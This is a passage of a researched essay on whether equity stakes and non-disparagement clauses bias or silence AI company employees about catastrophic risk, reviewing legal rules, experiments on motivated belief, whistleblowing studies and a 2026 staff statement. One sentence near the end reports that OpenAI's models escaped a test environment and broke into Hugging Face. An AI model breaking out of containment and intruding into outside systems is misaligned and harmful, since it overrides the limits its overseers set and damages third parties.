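In the UK, the result would depend on how she wrote the article. Calling the policy reckless is an opinion, and the law protects disclosures of information. She would have a stronger case if she explained that the policy let Northlight release a model before finishing its safety tests, and why this could endanger people. She could still be protected if she used public facts, since the law can cover drawing people's attention to something they already know. She would also be safer if she had raised the same problem with Northlight before she left.

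Even without this protection, she might not have to pay Northlight anything. If she had signed no non-disparagement clause, Northlight would have little to sue her for, because an honest opinion based on true and public facts is not normally defamation. If she had signed a hiring clause in California, Northlight could sue for breach of contract but might struggle to prove that one article had cost it a particular sum. California's procedure for quickly dismissing lawsuits that target speech on public issues might not help her, because in *Navellier v. Sletten* (2002) the state's Supreme Court suggested that a person who validly promises not to speak gives up the procedure's protection.

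Northlight could ask a court to enforce a severance clause by returning its money, or by awarding a fixed penalty if the agreement contained one. It might not need a court if the clause were backed by equity, because it could cancel her units and leave her to sue. She might well win, but she would have to risk most of her savings to publish the article.

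## Does a financial stake change what people believe?

Whistleblower laws can free employees to say what they believe, but they don't undo any effect money has already had on the belief itself. In experiments, people's sincere judgments tend to drift towards the side they are on, often within an hour, even when researchers pay them for accurate answers. It is less clear how much of this drift money causes. Some experiments found it in people who had nothing to gain, and one careful test of money alone found no drift.

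### Telling belief from talk

Suppose a man who is suing a driver says he expects to win $80,000. He may believe it, or he may be bluffing to get a better settlement. A researcher can find out by asking him in private and paying him if his answer turns out to be close. Bluffing would then make him less likely to be paid and wouldn't improve his settlement.

The researcher also has to choose at random who sues and who defends. ABA Journal's *Lawyers--Especially Men--May Be Too Optimistic About Case Outcomes, Survey Says* describes a survey of 481 American lawyers whose cases were heading for trial. Of the lawyers, 44 per cent did worse than the minimum goal they had named beforehand, and 24 per cent did better. Representing a client may have made the lawyers too hopeful, but they may also have taken cases they already believed in, an explanation that random assignment rules out.

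### Two sides predict the same award

In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues ran a series of experiments based on a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Two people played the plaintiff and the defendant, read the same 27 pages of testimony and tried to agree on a settlement. If they failed, a judge's ruling decided the matter. The judge had awarded $30,560, but the participants did not know this, and each had to predict the award before negotiating. In the version reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), participants earned an extra $1 if their prediction was within $5,000 of the award, according to Autor's lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006).

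In early experiments described in *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), plaintiffs predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did. The paper's own experiment rewarded 98 business students for accurate predictions. Plaintiffs still predicted an average of $21,783 more than the defendants they faced. Other pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, and their gap was only $4,676, too small to distinguish from chance. These students had the same stakes as the rest, so the ordinary plaintiffs and defendants had probably given too little thought to the evidence against them. Telling people about the bias had not helped in earlier work, where participants expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

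The 1995 experiment also varied whether people learned their role before reading the testimony or after reading it and making their predictions. Pairs who knew their roles from the start were less likely to settle, which suggests that the role influenced how they read the evidence. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated this experiment in a computer laboratory and found a much smaller difference in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival explanations fit the data, favoured the view that timing has no effect, though they still judged the replication a success. The original result probably overstated how much the timing matters.

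These litigants had both a side to defend and money at stake, so the experiments cannot show which caused the gap. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) studied people who had a side but no money at stake. In a classroom exercise based on a real insider trading case, 391 law students took the role of counsel for the government, counsel for the defendant, or judge. Most argued for ten minutes, after at most half an hour of reading. They then predicted anonymously how the Supreme Court would rule. Half of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with a fifth of the defendant's lawyers and two-fifths of the judges.

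Spamann reminded some students to answer as neutral observers, but this made no detectable difference. He did not pay the students for accuracy, but they also had no reason to bluff. An earlier study, *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014), also found that the bias persists after the role ends. People no longer have a motive to distort their view by then, so the bias may come from how they first interpreted the evidence.

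### Does the money matter, or the client?

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tried to separate the effect of pay from the effect of working for someone. They put 112 people into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each, to negotiate the sale of a company. The advisers first gave their clients advice that both sides could see. Then each adviser wrote a valuation for the experimenter alone, and earned $3 if it fell within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of finance and accounting professors had chosen.

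The sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Some advisers received a flat fee of $9, some shared in their client's gains, and some hoped the client would reward them with future business. The pay scheme made no significant difference to the private valuations, which were biased even among advisers on a flat fee, who gained nothing from a biased answer.

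This is weak evidence that money has no effect. The study had only 56 advisers, spread over three pay schemes, and those who shared in their client's gains earned just 50 cents for each $1 million on the price. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In a further experiment, Moore and colleagues paid every adviser a flat fee and also asked the buyers and sellers for private valuations, again with pay for accuracy. The valuations from buyers' advisers and sellers' advisers differed by about $5.2 million. Those from the buyers and sellers themselves, who profited from a good price, differed by about $7.4 million. Money might explain the extra gap of about $2 million, but buyers and sellers were also defending their own position instead of someone else's, and nobody tested whether the extra gap was due to chance.

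The advisers seem to have believed their valuations. In the same experiment, they could bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts'. More than half took the bet, though only a quarter were that close. Buyers' advisers in the earlier experiment also underestimated their own bias. They thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but they came out $4.2 million below the experts. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) had already argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far such conflicts have compromised them.

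Professional experience does not seem to protect people much. Moore and colleagues also gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 auditors at a large firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for those who imagined working for an outside investor. Years of experience made no difference. The cases were hypothetical and nobody paid the auditors for accuracy, so they may have been following a professional habit of accommodating clients. The experiment therefore isolates belief less well than the private valuations do.

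If working for one side is enough to shift a person's judgment, the job could still affect an AI company employee's view of the risk after they sell every share. The same effect could raise some risk estimates, because a researcher whose job is to find dangers in a model also works on one side of the argument.

### A stake with nothing to argue

A shareholder who never has to defend the company is in a different position from a lawyer or an adviser. Mayraz (2011) tested something close to this case in *Wishful Thinking*. He showed 145 Oxford students, none of them studying business, finance or economics, 12 charts of what he told them were wheat prices. They predicted each price at a later date, when it would be between £4,000 and £16,000. "Farmers" earned £1 more for every £1,000 the final price was higher, and "bakers" earned £1 more for every £1,000 it was lower. Both groups could also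 earn a bonus for accuracy. Neither group had a client, a case to argue or any influence on the price.

Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did, a difference of nearly 4 per cent of the possible range. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. Deliberate strategy would have reduced the gap, because a cautious farmer could predict a low price to collect the accuracy bonus when the wheat sold badly. Mayraz excluded thirteen students who admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their best guess. Including them reduces the gap to £390.

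The least confident students showed a smaller gap than the more confident ones, £276 compared with £628, though the difference could be chance. The opposite should have happened if students who thought prices were impossible to predict had just written down the number they hoped for. The experiment is the best evidence that a purely financial stake can shift a sincere belief, although the shift was modest and the stakes were a few pounds.

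### The comfort of a belief and the cost of an error

In *Wishful Thinking*, the economists Caplin and Leahy offer an explanation for why people might believe what suits them. They model people who get pleasure from their beliefs and therefore interpret information optimistically. A farmer, for example, enjoys expecting a high price but is worse off if the expectation leads to a bad decision.

Mayraz works out what a well-known model of this kind, Optimal Expectations, implies for his farmers. Let x be the amount by which a farmer raises the forecast above what the evidence supports. Each extra pound of forecast raises the income the farmer looks forward to by k, which is the size of the stake. Let a be the scale of the accuracy bonus, and v the farmer's uncertainty about the price (its variance, in statistical terms). With his scoring rule, an error of x lowers the expected bonus by ax²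 ÷ 2v. If the farmer gives weight w to the pleasure of looking forward and 1 − w to the money that finally arrives, the net benefit of the error is:

wkx − (1 − w)ax² ÷ 2v

The pleasure grows steadily with x, while the cost grows with its square. A small error therefore costs almost nothing, and the farmer always gains from at least a little optimism. The best point is where one more pound of optimism costs as much as it pleases, so that wk = (1 − w)ax ÷ v. Solving for x gives:

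x = [w ÷ (1 − w)] × kv ÷ a

The shift is larger when the stake k is larger, when the evidence is vaguer (a high v), and when errors do the person little harm (a low a). Late feedback also increases the shift, because the person may count only a fraction d of the harm if it arrives years later or may never arrive. Replacing a with da shows that someone who counts half the harm should shift twice as far.

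The same formula can describe an employee who lowers a risk estimate instead of raising a price forecast. The comfort is the prospect of enjoying the equity with a clear conscience, and the downside is whatever the employee would suffer by acting on an estimate that is too low.

The experiment supports the claim about vague evidence. The gap between farmers and bakers was £635 in the six charts that students found hardest to predict, compared with £269 in the other six. The results on the size of the stake were inconclusive. When Mayraz halved the payment for each £1,000 of price, the gap fell by roughly half, but only 24 students took part in those sessions.

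The part about the cost of errors failed its test. According to the formula, a bonus five times as large should cut the gap to a fifth:

| Maximum accuracy bonus | Students | Gap measured | Gap expected, starting from £298 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 68 | £298 | £298 |
| £2 | 25 | £569 | £149 |
| £5 | 39 | £645 | £60 |

The apparent rise in the measured gap could be chance, but a fall as steep as the formula requires does not fit the data. Mayraz therefore prefers a simpler model, in which people do not weigh costs at all and just find pleasant outcomes more likely. If c is a person's general optimism, the shift is:

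x = ckv

This formula doesn't include how much harm an error would do, so an employee who would suffer badly from a mistaken belief would be no less likely to hold it. But the test compared bonuses of £1 and £5, and people may take more care when their lives or savings depend on the answer. Mayraz notes that people with a lot at stake can also pay for better information, which would make the evidence less vague and so reduce the shift in belief.

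### Experiments that found little or nothing

Kai Barron's *Belief updating* (2021) tested for wishful thinking about money and did not find it. Participants would earn more if one of two possible states of the world was true. They received a series of clues and reported how likely they thought each state was. If money distorted their beliefs, they would respond more strongly to clues that pointed to the higher payment than to clues that pointed to the lower one. On average, they responded about equally to both, and their estimates were close to what probability theory requires. Individuals made many mistakes, but no sizeable group consistently favoured good news.

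Barron's clues had a known reliability, so a careful person could approximate the correct answer to each question, whereas the charts in the wheat experiment had no correct answer. Both results make sense if vague evidence lets people's wishes influence their beliefs. This is an explanation after the fact, though, and the experiments also differed in that Barron tested how people respond to new information, while Mayraz compared their overall forecasts.

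Later experiments suggest that fear may matter more than hope. In preregistered studies with more than 1,100 people, participants said which of two patterns they saw. One pattern meant that they might receive a mild electric shock or lose money. People were worse at recognising the threatening pattern, especially when the image was unclear. The effect disappeared when a pattern meant that they might gain money instead. This fits poorly with the wheat experiment, in which nobody could lose money.

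Seybert (2009), in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, described the evidence that people overestimate the chance of outcomes they want as "weak and controversial", but the evidence that they bet more heavily on those outcomes was strong. Other people can mistake these bets for a sign of good information, and in laboratory markets this spread optimism from one trader to another. Similarly, AI company employees who see colleagues keeping their shares may conclude that those colleagues know something reassuring.

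Laboratory results may also exaggerate what happens elsewhere. Forsythe and colleagues (1999) studied markets in which people trade on election results. Traders seemed to give higher probabilities to the outcomes they preferred, but their mistakes were larger and lasted longer in the laboratory than in real election markets. Even in the laboratory, prices matched predictions quite closely on average. These findings are only mildly reassuring, because an estimate of catastrophic risk has no such market to correct it.

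### What finance staff did with their own homes

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged home loans into securities and sold them to investors. Many people later assumed that the staff who did this knew house prices would crash and kept quiet to protect their bonuses. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) checked this by looking at what 400 mid-level managers in the business did with their own homes between 2004 and 2006. They compared the managers with two groups who had no special knowledge of housing: lawyers, and financial analysts who covered other industries.

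If the managers had seen the crash coming, they should have sold, or at least avoided buying. Instead, they bought second homes and moved into more expensive ones. Their home investments also did significantly worse than those of the comparison groups, according to a passage Kling quotes in *Knowledge vs. Incentives*. This behaviour cost them money, so it is hard to see how it could have been a bluff. Their jobs already depended on housing, so even those with mild doubts had a reason to be more careful than other people.

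The study is very good evidence of what the managers believed, but much weaker evidence of why. They might have talked themselves into optimism because their income depended on it, but people already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to join the industry, and some may have used bad models. An early draft of the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012), found that real estate lawyers did better with their homes than the managers did. Expertise in property therefore did not necessarily lead to bad decisions about housing, though the lawyers differed from the managers in more than their incentives.

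Cheng and colleagues suggest that wishful thinking may have spread through the financial sector as groupthink, and they cite the economist Roland Bénabou's work on collective wilful blindness. In AI companies, as in the mortgage business, colleagues with the same stake discuss the same risk every day, and each can take the others' calm as evidence that the risk is low.

### Where belief and strategy are mixed

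Other well-known field studies show that money influences what experts publish, but reveal less about what they think. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Roni Michaely and Kent Womack (1999) compared analysts' advice on newly listed companies. Shares recommended by analysts at the bank that had organised the listing later did worse than shares recommended by analysts at banks with no such tie.

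Analysts whose bank did business with a company may have sincerely admired it, or may have praised it to keep its business. Banks may also have won the clients whose prospects their analysts already overrated. At least some of the praise was insincere. In emails published by New York's attorney general in 2002, Merrill Lynch analysts privately disparaged shares that the firm was recommending to the public. Like Ben, those analysts concealed what they really thought, whereas Anna had come to believe her estimate.

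Research on drugs has the same limitation. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Andreas Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that had compared studies by funding source. It found that studies sponsored by a manufacturer were 27 per cent more likely to report that the product worked, and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

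A shift in the researchers' beliefs could explain part of this. But companies can also choose to test the drugs most likely to succeed, compare them with a weak alternative or leave bad results unpublished. The review is much larger than any of the experiments on belief, but it is weaker evidence that beliefs shifted, because these choices could produce the whole pattern without changing any researcher's mind.

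### How far does catastrophic AI risk fit?

The evidence on catastrophic AI risk is very vague, and experts who have studied the question for years disagree widely. Mayraz treats this kind of disagreement as a sign that wishful thinking can affect what people believe. A test that a model plainly passes or fails leaves little to interpret, but wishful thinking can easily influence the answers to a staff survey like the one Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.6.

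Feedback on predictions of catastrophe also comes late. An engineer who expects a model to pass a test finds out within days, but an employee who puts the chance of catastrophe over the next twenty years at 2 per cent may never find out whether that estimate was right, because twenty safe years would be likely even if the true chance were 20 per cent. It is also impossible to pay people for correctly predicting human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the money.

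The personal harm from an error is harder to judge. A catastrophe could kill the employee, but one person's estimate rarely changes what the company does. In the model that weighs a belief's comfort against its harm, a false belief therefore does the employee almost no harm. A chief executive's estimate matters much more, so the model implies that executives should be more careful, but the wheat experiment gives little reason to expect that they will be.

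AI company staff and outsiders differ less in what they want to be true than farmers and bakers do. A baker gains from the low price that hurts the farmer, but hardly anyone gains from an AI catastrophe. People without shares also want to live, so they have the same reason as Anthropic's staff to hope that the danger is small. With the earlier figures of $12 million for a life and $10 million for shares, the shares make up less than half of what a selfish employee would lose. Equity would then add to a wish that outsiders already have. Comparing insiders with outsiders would miss the part of the error that both groups share, and the experiments with electric shocks suggest that this part could be substantial.

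The size of the effect is also unknown, because no experiment has given people $10 million in unvested shares and followed them for four years. Such a stake might shift beliefs far more than a few pounds did, particularly among colleagues who reassure one another. But AI company staff also have much longer than an hour to think, and many regularly hear the case against their employer. Babcock's students lost most of their bias after writing down the weaknesses of their own side. Employees who have to search a colleague's risk report for gaps do something similar, so their beliefs may shift less than those of employees who only read the conclusion.

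A financial stake is probably most likely to sway judgments that are both vague and important for sales, such as whether a model that has passed every available test is safe enough to release. A delay would cost the company money immediately, while evidence that the release was a mistake might arrive years later or not at all.

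## Do equity and non-disparagement clauses keep people from speaking?

An employee who still thinks a model is dangerous may keep quiet about it. The best evidence on this comes from other industries, where economists have studied accounting fraud, online reviews of employers and rewards for informants. Contracts seem to keep people quiet, though the evidence that equity does so is weaker. People often obey job restrictions that a court wouldn't enforce.

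### Staff options at companies that misreported their accounts

When a company inflates its profits, staff who hold stock options have a reason not to expose it, because the false profits support the share price. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, tested whether options keep ordinary employees quiet. They studied 784 cases from 1996 to 2011 in which shareholders sued a total of 663 American companies for misreporting their accounts. The control group was every other company in a database of executive pay, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016).

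Posner (2016) gives the average size of the option grants:

| Companies | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a percentage of the company's shares |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the misreporting | 2.17 |
| Accused companies, during the misreporting | 2.49 |
| Accused companies, after it became public | 1.67 |
| Control companies | 1.62 |

Whistleblowing was rarer where option grants were larger. During the misreporting, accused companies without a whistleblower granted options on 2.44 per cent of their shares, compared with 1.37 per cent at companies where an employee went to a regulator or the press. (Both figures are below the overall 2.49 per cent, so they probably come from a slightly different set of cases.) Staff at the companies without a whistleblower also held more options in total, covering 6.14 per cent of the shares, compared with 3.47 per cent at the others.

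These are correlations, because companies choose how many options to grant. A company that runs short of cash, for instance, may pay its staff in options and also be tempted to inflate its profits. Call and colleagues compared each accused company with itself in years without violations, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as its industry. That comparison doesn't rule out the effect of a cash shortage that began at the same time as the misreporting. Nearly two-thirds of the gap in option grants between the accused companies and the control companies also existed before the misreporting started, so an attempt to buy silence could explain only the rest.

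Call and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was "circumstantial" because they could not observe why anyone spoke or kept quiet. Sloan (2016) agreed in a published *Discussion* of the paper and found the results puzzling in several respects. In *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019) later found that neither of two rival explanations, cash shortages and an overvalued share price, accounted for why companies that gave staff more options also did more to steer their reported profits. Their tests make a cash shortage a less likely explanation for the grants but did not cover whistleblowing.

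Even if options do reduce whistleblowing, some employees may stay quiet because they have persuaded themselves that the accounts are accurate. Researchers who only count whistleblowers can't distinguish these employees from colleagues who knew the accounts were false and said nothing.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) tested whether equity has the opposite effect, leading employees to watch over the company as other owners do and expose fraud before it ruins them. The study covered 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and found no sign that large option holdings made employees more likely to expose fraud. But it counted holdings as large if they averaged more than $6,699 per employee, which is probably less than a thousandth of what a typical Anthropic employee holds.

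*How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, suggests that the effect of options depends on when they vest. The researchers asked 211 people whether they would report a fraud, and varied how soon their options would vest and whether the options were worth anything. When vesting was far off, people were more willing to report if their options were worthless, as one would expect if money keeps people quiet. When vesting was close, they were more willing if the options were valuable, even though they had the most to lose from being fired. Some may have planned to sell before reporting. Half of the participants who held options in real life said they would sell their stock if they discovered a fraud and had the chance, which would be illegal insider trading. The paper is a draft under substantial revision, and it measured only what people said they would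 do.

### Three states loosen the clauses

Evidence on contracts is stronger because lawmakers changed what some contracts could forbid. Laws that took effect in California, New Jersey and Illinois in 2019 and 2020 stopped employers from using contracts to hide unlawful conduct at work, such as harassment. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) studied what happened to reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their current and former employers. The paper's definition of "NDA" includes non-disparagement clauses.

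These agreements cover about 57 per cent of American workers, from 41 per cent in construction to 70 per cent in professional, scientific and technical services. If the agreements had been keeping people quiet, the new laws should have changed reviews most in the industries where the agreements were most common. Sockin and colleagues compared how reviews changed after the laws in industries with many and few agreements, both in the three states and in states that had not changed their rules. A national trend in how people write reviews would affect both groups of states, so it could not explain the result.

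Reviews became more negative, especially in industries where the agreements were common. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that average ratings fell by about 6 per cent and that mentions of harassment rose by 24 per cent. Reviewers wrote about 8 per cent more in the "cons" section, while the "pros" section stayed the same length. Ratings fell mostly at employers that already had low ones.

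Reviewers also became 20 per cent less likely to conceal identifying details such as their job title, according to an earlier version of the study from 2022. The change was larger for reviews that were more negative or mentioned harassment, which suggests that fear of retaliation had been holding people back.

There is little reason to think that these laws would have made workplaces worse, though that could also explain the rise in complaints. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an early draft, found that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited NDAs. If that finding is right, people complained more even though conditions had improved.

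Publicity is a more serious rival explanation. The laws followed the #MeToo movement, which encouraged people to talk about harassment regardless of their contracts. Sockin and colleagues attributed 20 to 30 per cent of the changes in ratings and concealment to news coverage of NDAs. The laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, so the study cannot show how much difference changing the contracts alone would have made.

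Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that companies received more news coverage after states weakened NDAs. The articles were more negative and moved share prices more. The increase came mainly from stories about legal problems and corporate social responsibility, and was concentrated among companies with many employees and already high media attention.

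These studies are much better evidence about silence than the work on stock options, because the laws did not change anyone's equity or give workers a new reason to think badly of their employer. Workers who wrote harsher reviews afterwards had most likely been holding back things they already believed.

However, companies may respond to such laws in unwelcome ways. *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2026) found that start-ups hired about 8 per cent fewer women after states weakened NDAs in harassment cases. The fall was concentrated among junior women, who are more likely to be harassed. An AI company that could no longer forbid criticism might similarly avoid hiring people it expected to criticise it.

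### Obeying a clause that no court would enforce

A clause can keep someone from speaking even if no court enforces it, as long as they believe it is enforceable or don't want to find out whether it is. Sockin and colleagues describe a woman who spoke on a podcast about racism she had experienced at a large technology company. Almost as soon as the episode came out, she asked the host to remove it because she had forgotten she was under an NDA. They also quote an employment attorney who advises companies to send "a strong letter" to employees who post bad reviews, since this may be enough to get the review removed.

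Most systematic evidence on unenforceable terms concerns noncompetes, which are promises not to work for a competitor. Starr, Prescott and Bishara surveyed 11,505 people for *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force* (2020). They found that employers use noncompetes even in American states that do not enforce them, and that only 10 per cent of employees negotiate over them. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), a companion paper, found that people with noncompetes changed jobs less often, and were less likely to move to a competitor when they did, whether or not their state enforced the clause.

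People who sign noncompetes may differ from those who don't, for example by being more attached to their employer, so this is also a correlation. In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, Prescott and Starr (2024) got better evidence of cause by telling some employees whether their noncompete was enforceable. The information changed what people believed and what they said they would do. But people who learned that their noncompete was unenforceable still seemed to consider it when deciding about a new job. Some may have wanted to keep their word, and others may have feared a lawsuit they would probably win.

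*Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, 2026) is the most rigorous test. It used about 14,000 job offers from two finance firms to freelance recruiters. Every contract contained an NDA, and the researchers randomly assigned a noncompete to some of them. Removing the noncompete increased movement between competing employers by 36 to 52 per cent and raised workers' total earnings from the two firms by 12 to 17 per cent. The researchers found no evidence that removing it led anyone to leak secrets.

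*Clause and Effect* reports that many of the recruiters appeared unaware of the noncompete until the firm contacted them after the job had ended. A clause cannot deter people who have forgotten it, but it can once their employer sends a letter reminding them. Google DeepMind staff who checked their contracts after a colleague resigned in October 2026 had a similar experience, though their reminder did not come from Google.

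None of these experiments tested promises not to criticise. Such promises could be easier to break than noncompetes, since writing an article takes less effort than changing jobs. They could also be more effective, because criticising a former employer, unlike taking a new job, usually brings in no money to offset the risk of being sued.

### What happens to people who expose fraud

In Dyck and colleagues' study, employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds that companies did not reveal themselves, more than auditors, journalists, the SEC or any other source. That was still only 27 cases, even though few large frauds can happen without several employees knowing.

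Ten of the 27 whistleblowers hid their identity. Of the 17 who were named, 14 said the company had fired them, pushed them to resign or significantly changed their duties. Many said they would not blow the whistle again. These people had chosen to speak despite the risk, so those who kept quiet may have expected worse. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect, though their data ended only two years later.

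*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found milder consequences in a much larger group. The researchers followed up to 1,168 employees who had sued under the False Claims Act, which rewards people for exposing fraud against the American government. According to the whistleblowers' own lawsuits, employers retaliated against nearly four-fifths of them and fired more than a third. The whistleblowers' later incomes were only about 7 to 9 per cent lower than those of similar colleagues, a loss of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. The researchers estimated income from the neighbourhoods where people lived, so they could easily have missed a fall in pay that didn't make someone move.

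Among 89 whistleblowers with online career profiles, the average person found new work within about a year. For 52 per cent, the next job was as good as the old one or better. Another 21 per cent became self-employed, and 35 per cent changed industry. These figures probably overstate how well whistleblowers fare, because people whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep such a profile.

Status also seems to help people speak up. Half of the financial analysts who exposed a fraud in Dyck and colleagues' study were already in a prestigious national ranking, compared with about a tenth of the other analysts who covered the same companies. Over the next two years, the whistleblowers were less likely to be demoted. Successful analysts may have had less to fear from angry companies, or people may have been more willing to believe them.

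### Can money also buy speech?

If people stay quiet to avoid losing money, the chance of a reward should encourage some of them to speak. The False Claims Act gives whistleblowers 15 to 30 per cent of the money the government recovers. Healthcare staff have the best chance of such a reward because their companies do a lot of business with the government. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare but only 14 per cent in other industries. In three settled cases, the rewards were $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

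Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, and the comparison includes only 27 employee whistleblowers. The researchers checked whether regulation or flatter management could explain the difference, and neither did. Weak lawsuits were less common in healthcare, so the rewards apparently had not led to many false accusations.

Dey and colleagues had a better test, because three appeals court decisions made rewards more generous in some parts of the United States at different times. Courts in those areas then received 6.9 per cent more whistleblower lawsuits. The government investigated the cases for longer and was more likely to join them, and more of them settled. Whistleblowers were no less likely to raise the problem inside the company first. The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, which would cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than two decades.

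Psychologists and economists have also studied whether payment weakens the moral reasons for speaking. In a laboratory experiment, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017, *Motivating Whistleblowers*) found little sign that it does, and rewards made whistleblowing significantly more likely. A survey experiment described by NC State (2015) was less encouraging. Raising the reward made people more willing to report a fraud if they had been offered money from the start, but not if they had initially been offered none. One of the researchers concluded that an early offer of money had turned reporting into an economic decision, so an offer that seemed too small could put people off.

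Another possible drawback of very large whistleblower rewards is that managers may stop telling staff about problems. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a theoretical model in which this happens when managers expect staff to report everything. An AI company that reacted this way might show worrying test results to fewer people, leaving fewer employees able to judge the risk.

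Existing whistleblower rewards would rarely match what AI company staff could lose. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. To replace $10 million in unvested equity, an employee would need to be certain of a penalty of about $33 million at the highest rate, or $100 million at the lowest. The company must also have broken securities law.

### From fraud to forecasts of catastrophe

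Fraud is a past act that documents can prove, so an employee who reveals false accounts may be vindicated within a few years. An AI researcher who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe is making a forecast that well-informed colleagues dispute. The researcher may never be proved right, and would get little protection from most whistleblower laws. Six of the 17 named whistleblowers in Dyck and colleagues' study also seem to have spoken partly to avoid liability for the fraud. A researcher whose company is taking a lawful risk usually doesn't have to worry about liability.

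The lack of proof also makes a warning less costly to shareholders. Share prices fell by about 20 per cent on average in the two days around the exposure of a fraud. A fall that large would cost an employee with $10 million in equity $2 million, far more than a disputed warning about AI usually would. If options did keep staff quiet at the companies Call and colleagues studied, fear of a falling share price was probably a large part of the reason. At an AI company, the possible loss of a job and its unvested equity would usually matter more than a fall in the share price.

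AI company staff have some advantages over an accountant at an ordinary firm. Journalists and politicians want to hear from them, so they don't need a regulator to take up their case. Their skills are also in demand, so a new employer may offer equity to replace what they forfeit. The new equity helps less if it comes from another AI company, because they would again own part of a business whose dangers they wanted to discuss. It also does nothing for someone whose old company threatens to take back vested equity.

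The research on contracts applies to AI more directly than the research on options, because people can fear a lawsuit whether or not they can prove what they say. Glassdoor reviewers held back even though they could write anonymously. A well-known AI researcher who criticises a former employer under their own name is much easier to sue, and may have millions of dollars to lose. But the three states freed people to talk about unlawful conduct, and an AI researcher may want to criticise something legal, so the Glassdoor results can't show how many more AI researchers would speak if companies dropped their clauses.

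Some warnings about AI resemble reports of fraud. If a company skipped safety tests it had promised to investors, an employee could prove it with internal records and perhaps receive a reward. But an employee who thinks the promised tests are too weak to detect the danger would have no such proof and could not expect a reward.

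## What have staff with stakes said about catastrophic risk?

People who own a lot of AI company equity have said in public, under their own names, that AI could kill everyone, so having a stake does not stop everyone from speaking about the risk. But most of these statements were about AI in general, and many had the employer's approval. Staff have much more rarely criticised their own company while still working there.

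### "Pacing the Frontier"

The statement "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The signers saw "a real risk" that AI would soon automate AI research and that progress would then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signers he had talked to did not want a pause.

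akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day. It had 1,134 signers, of whom 267 were anonymous but gave their employer:

| Employer | Signers | Anonymous signers | Share anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| All | 1,134 | 267 | 24% |

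By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison.

The named signatures are good evidence that staff can talk about catastrophic risk. When *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared in 2024, every signer who still worked at OpenAI withheld their name. Two years later, 272 OpenAI employees signed a warning by name on its first day. At least five of Anthropic's seven founders also signed it, and each founder's shares were worth about $19 billion by late November. Joshua Achiam had told a court that spring that his OpenAI equity was worth more than $10 million. He added a comment to the warning that some AI abilities "may justify pacing at this point", though he hoped the government's tools would not be excessive.

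Signing carried little risk, however, because an engineer who publicly agrees with the company's chief scientist has little reason to fear dismissal. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did two chief executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Tantum Collins of the start-up Inherent. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

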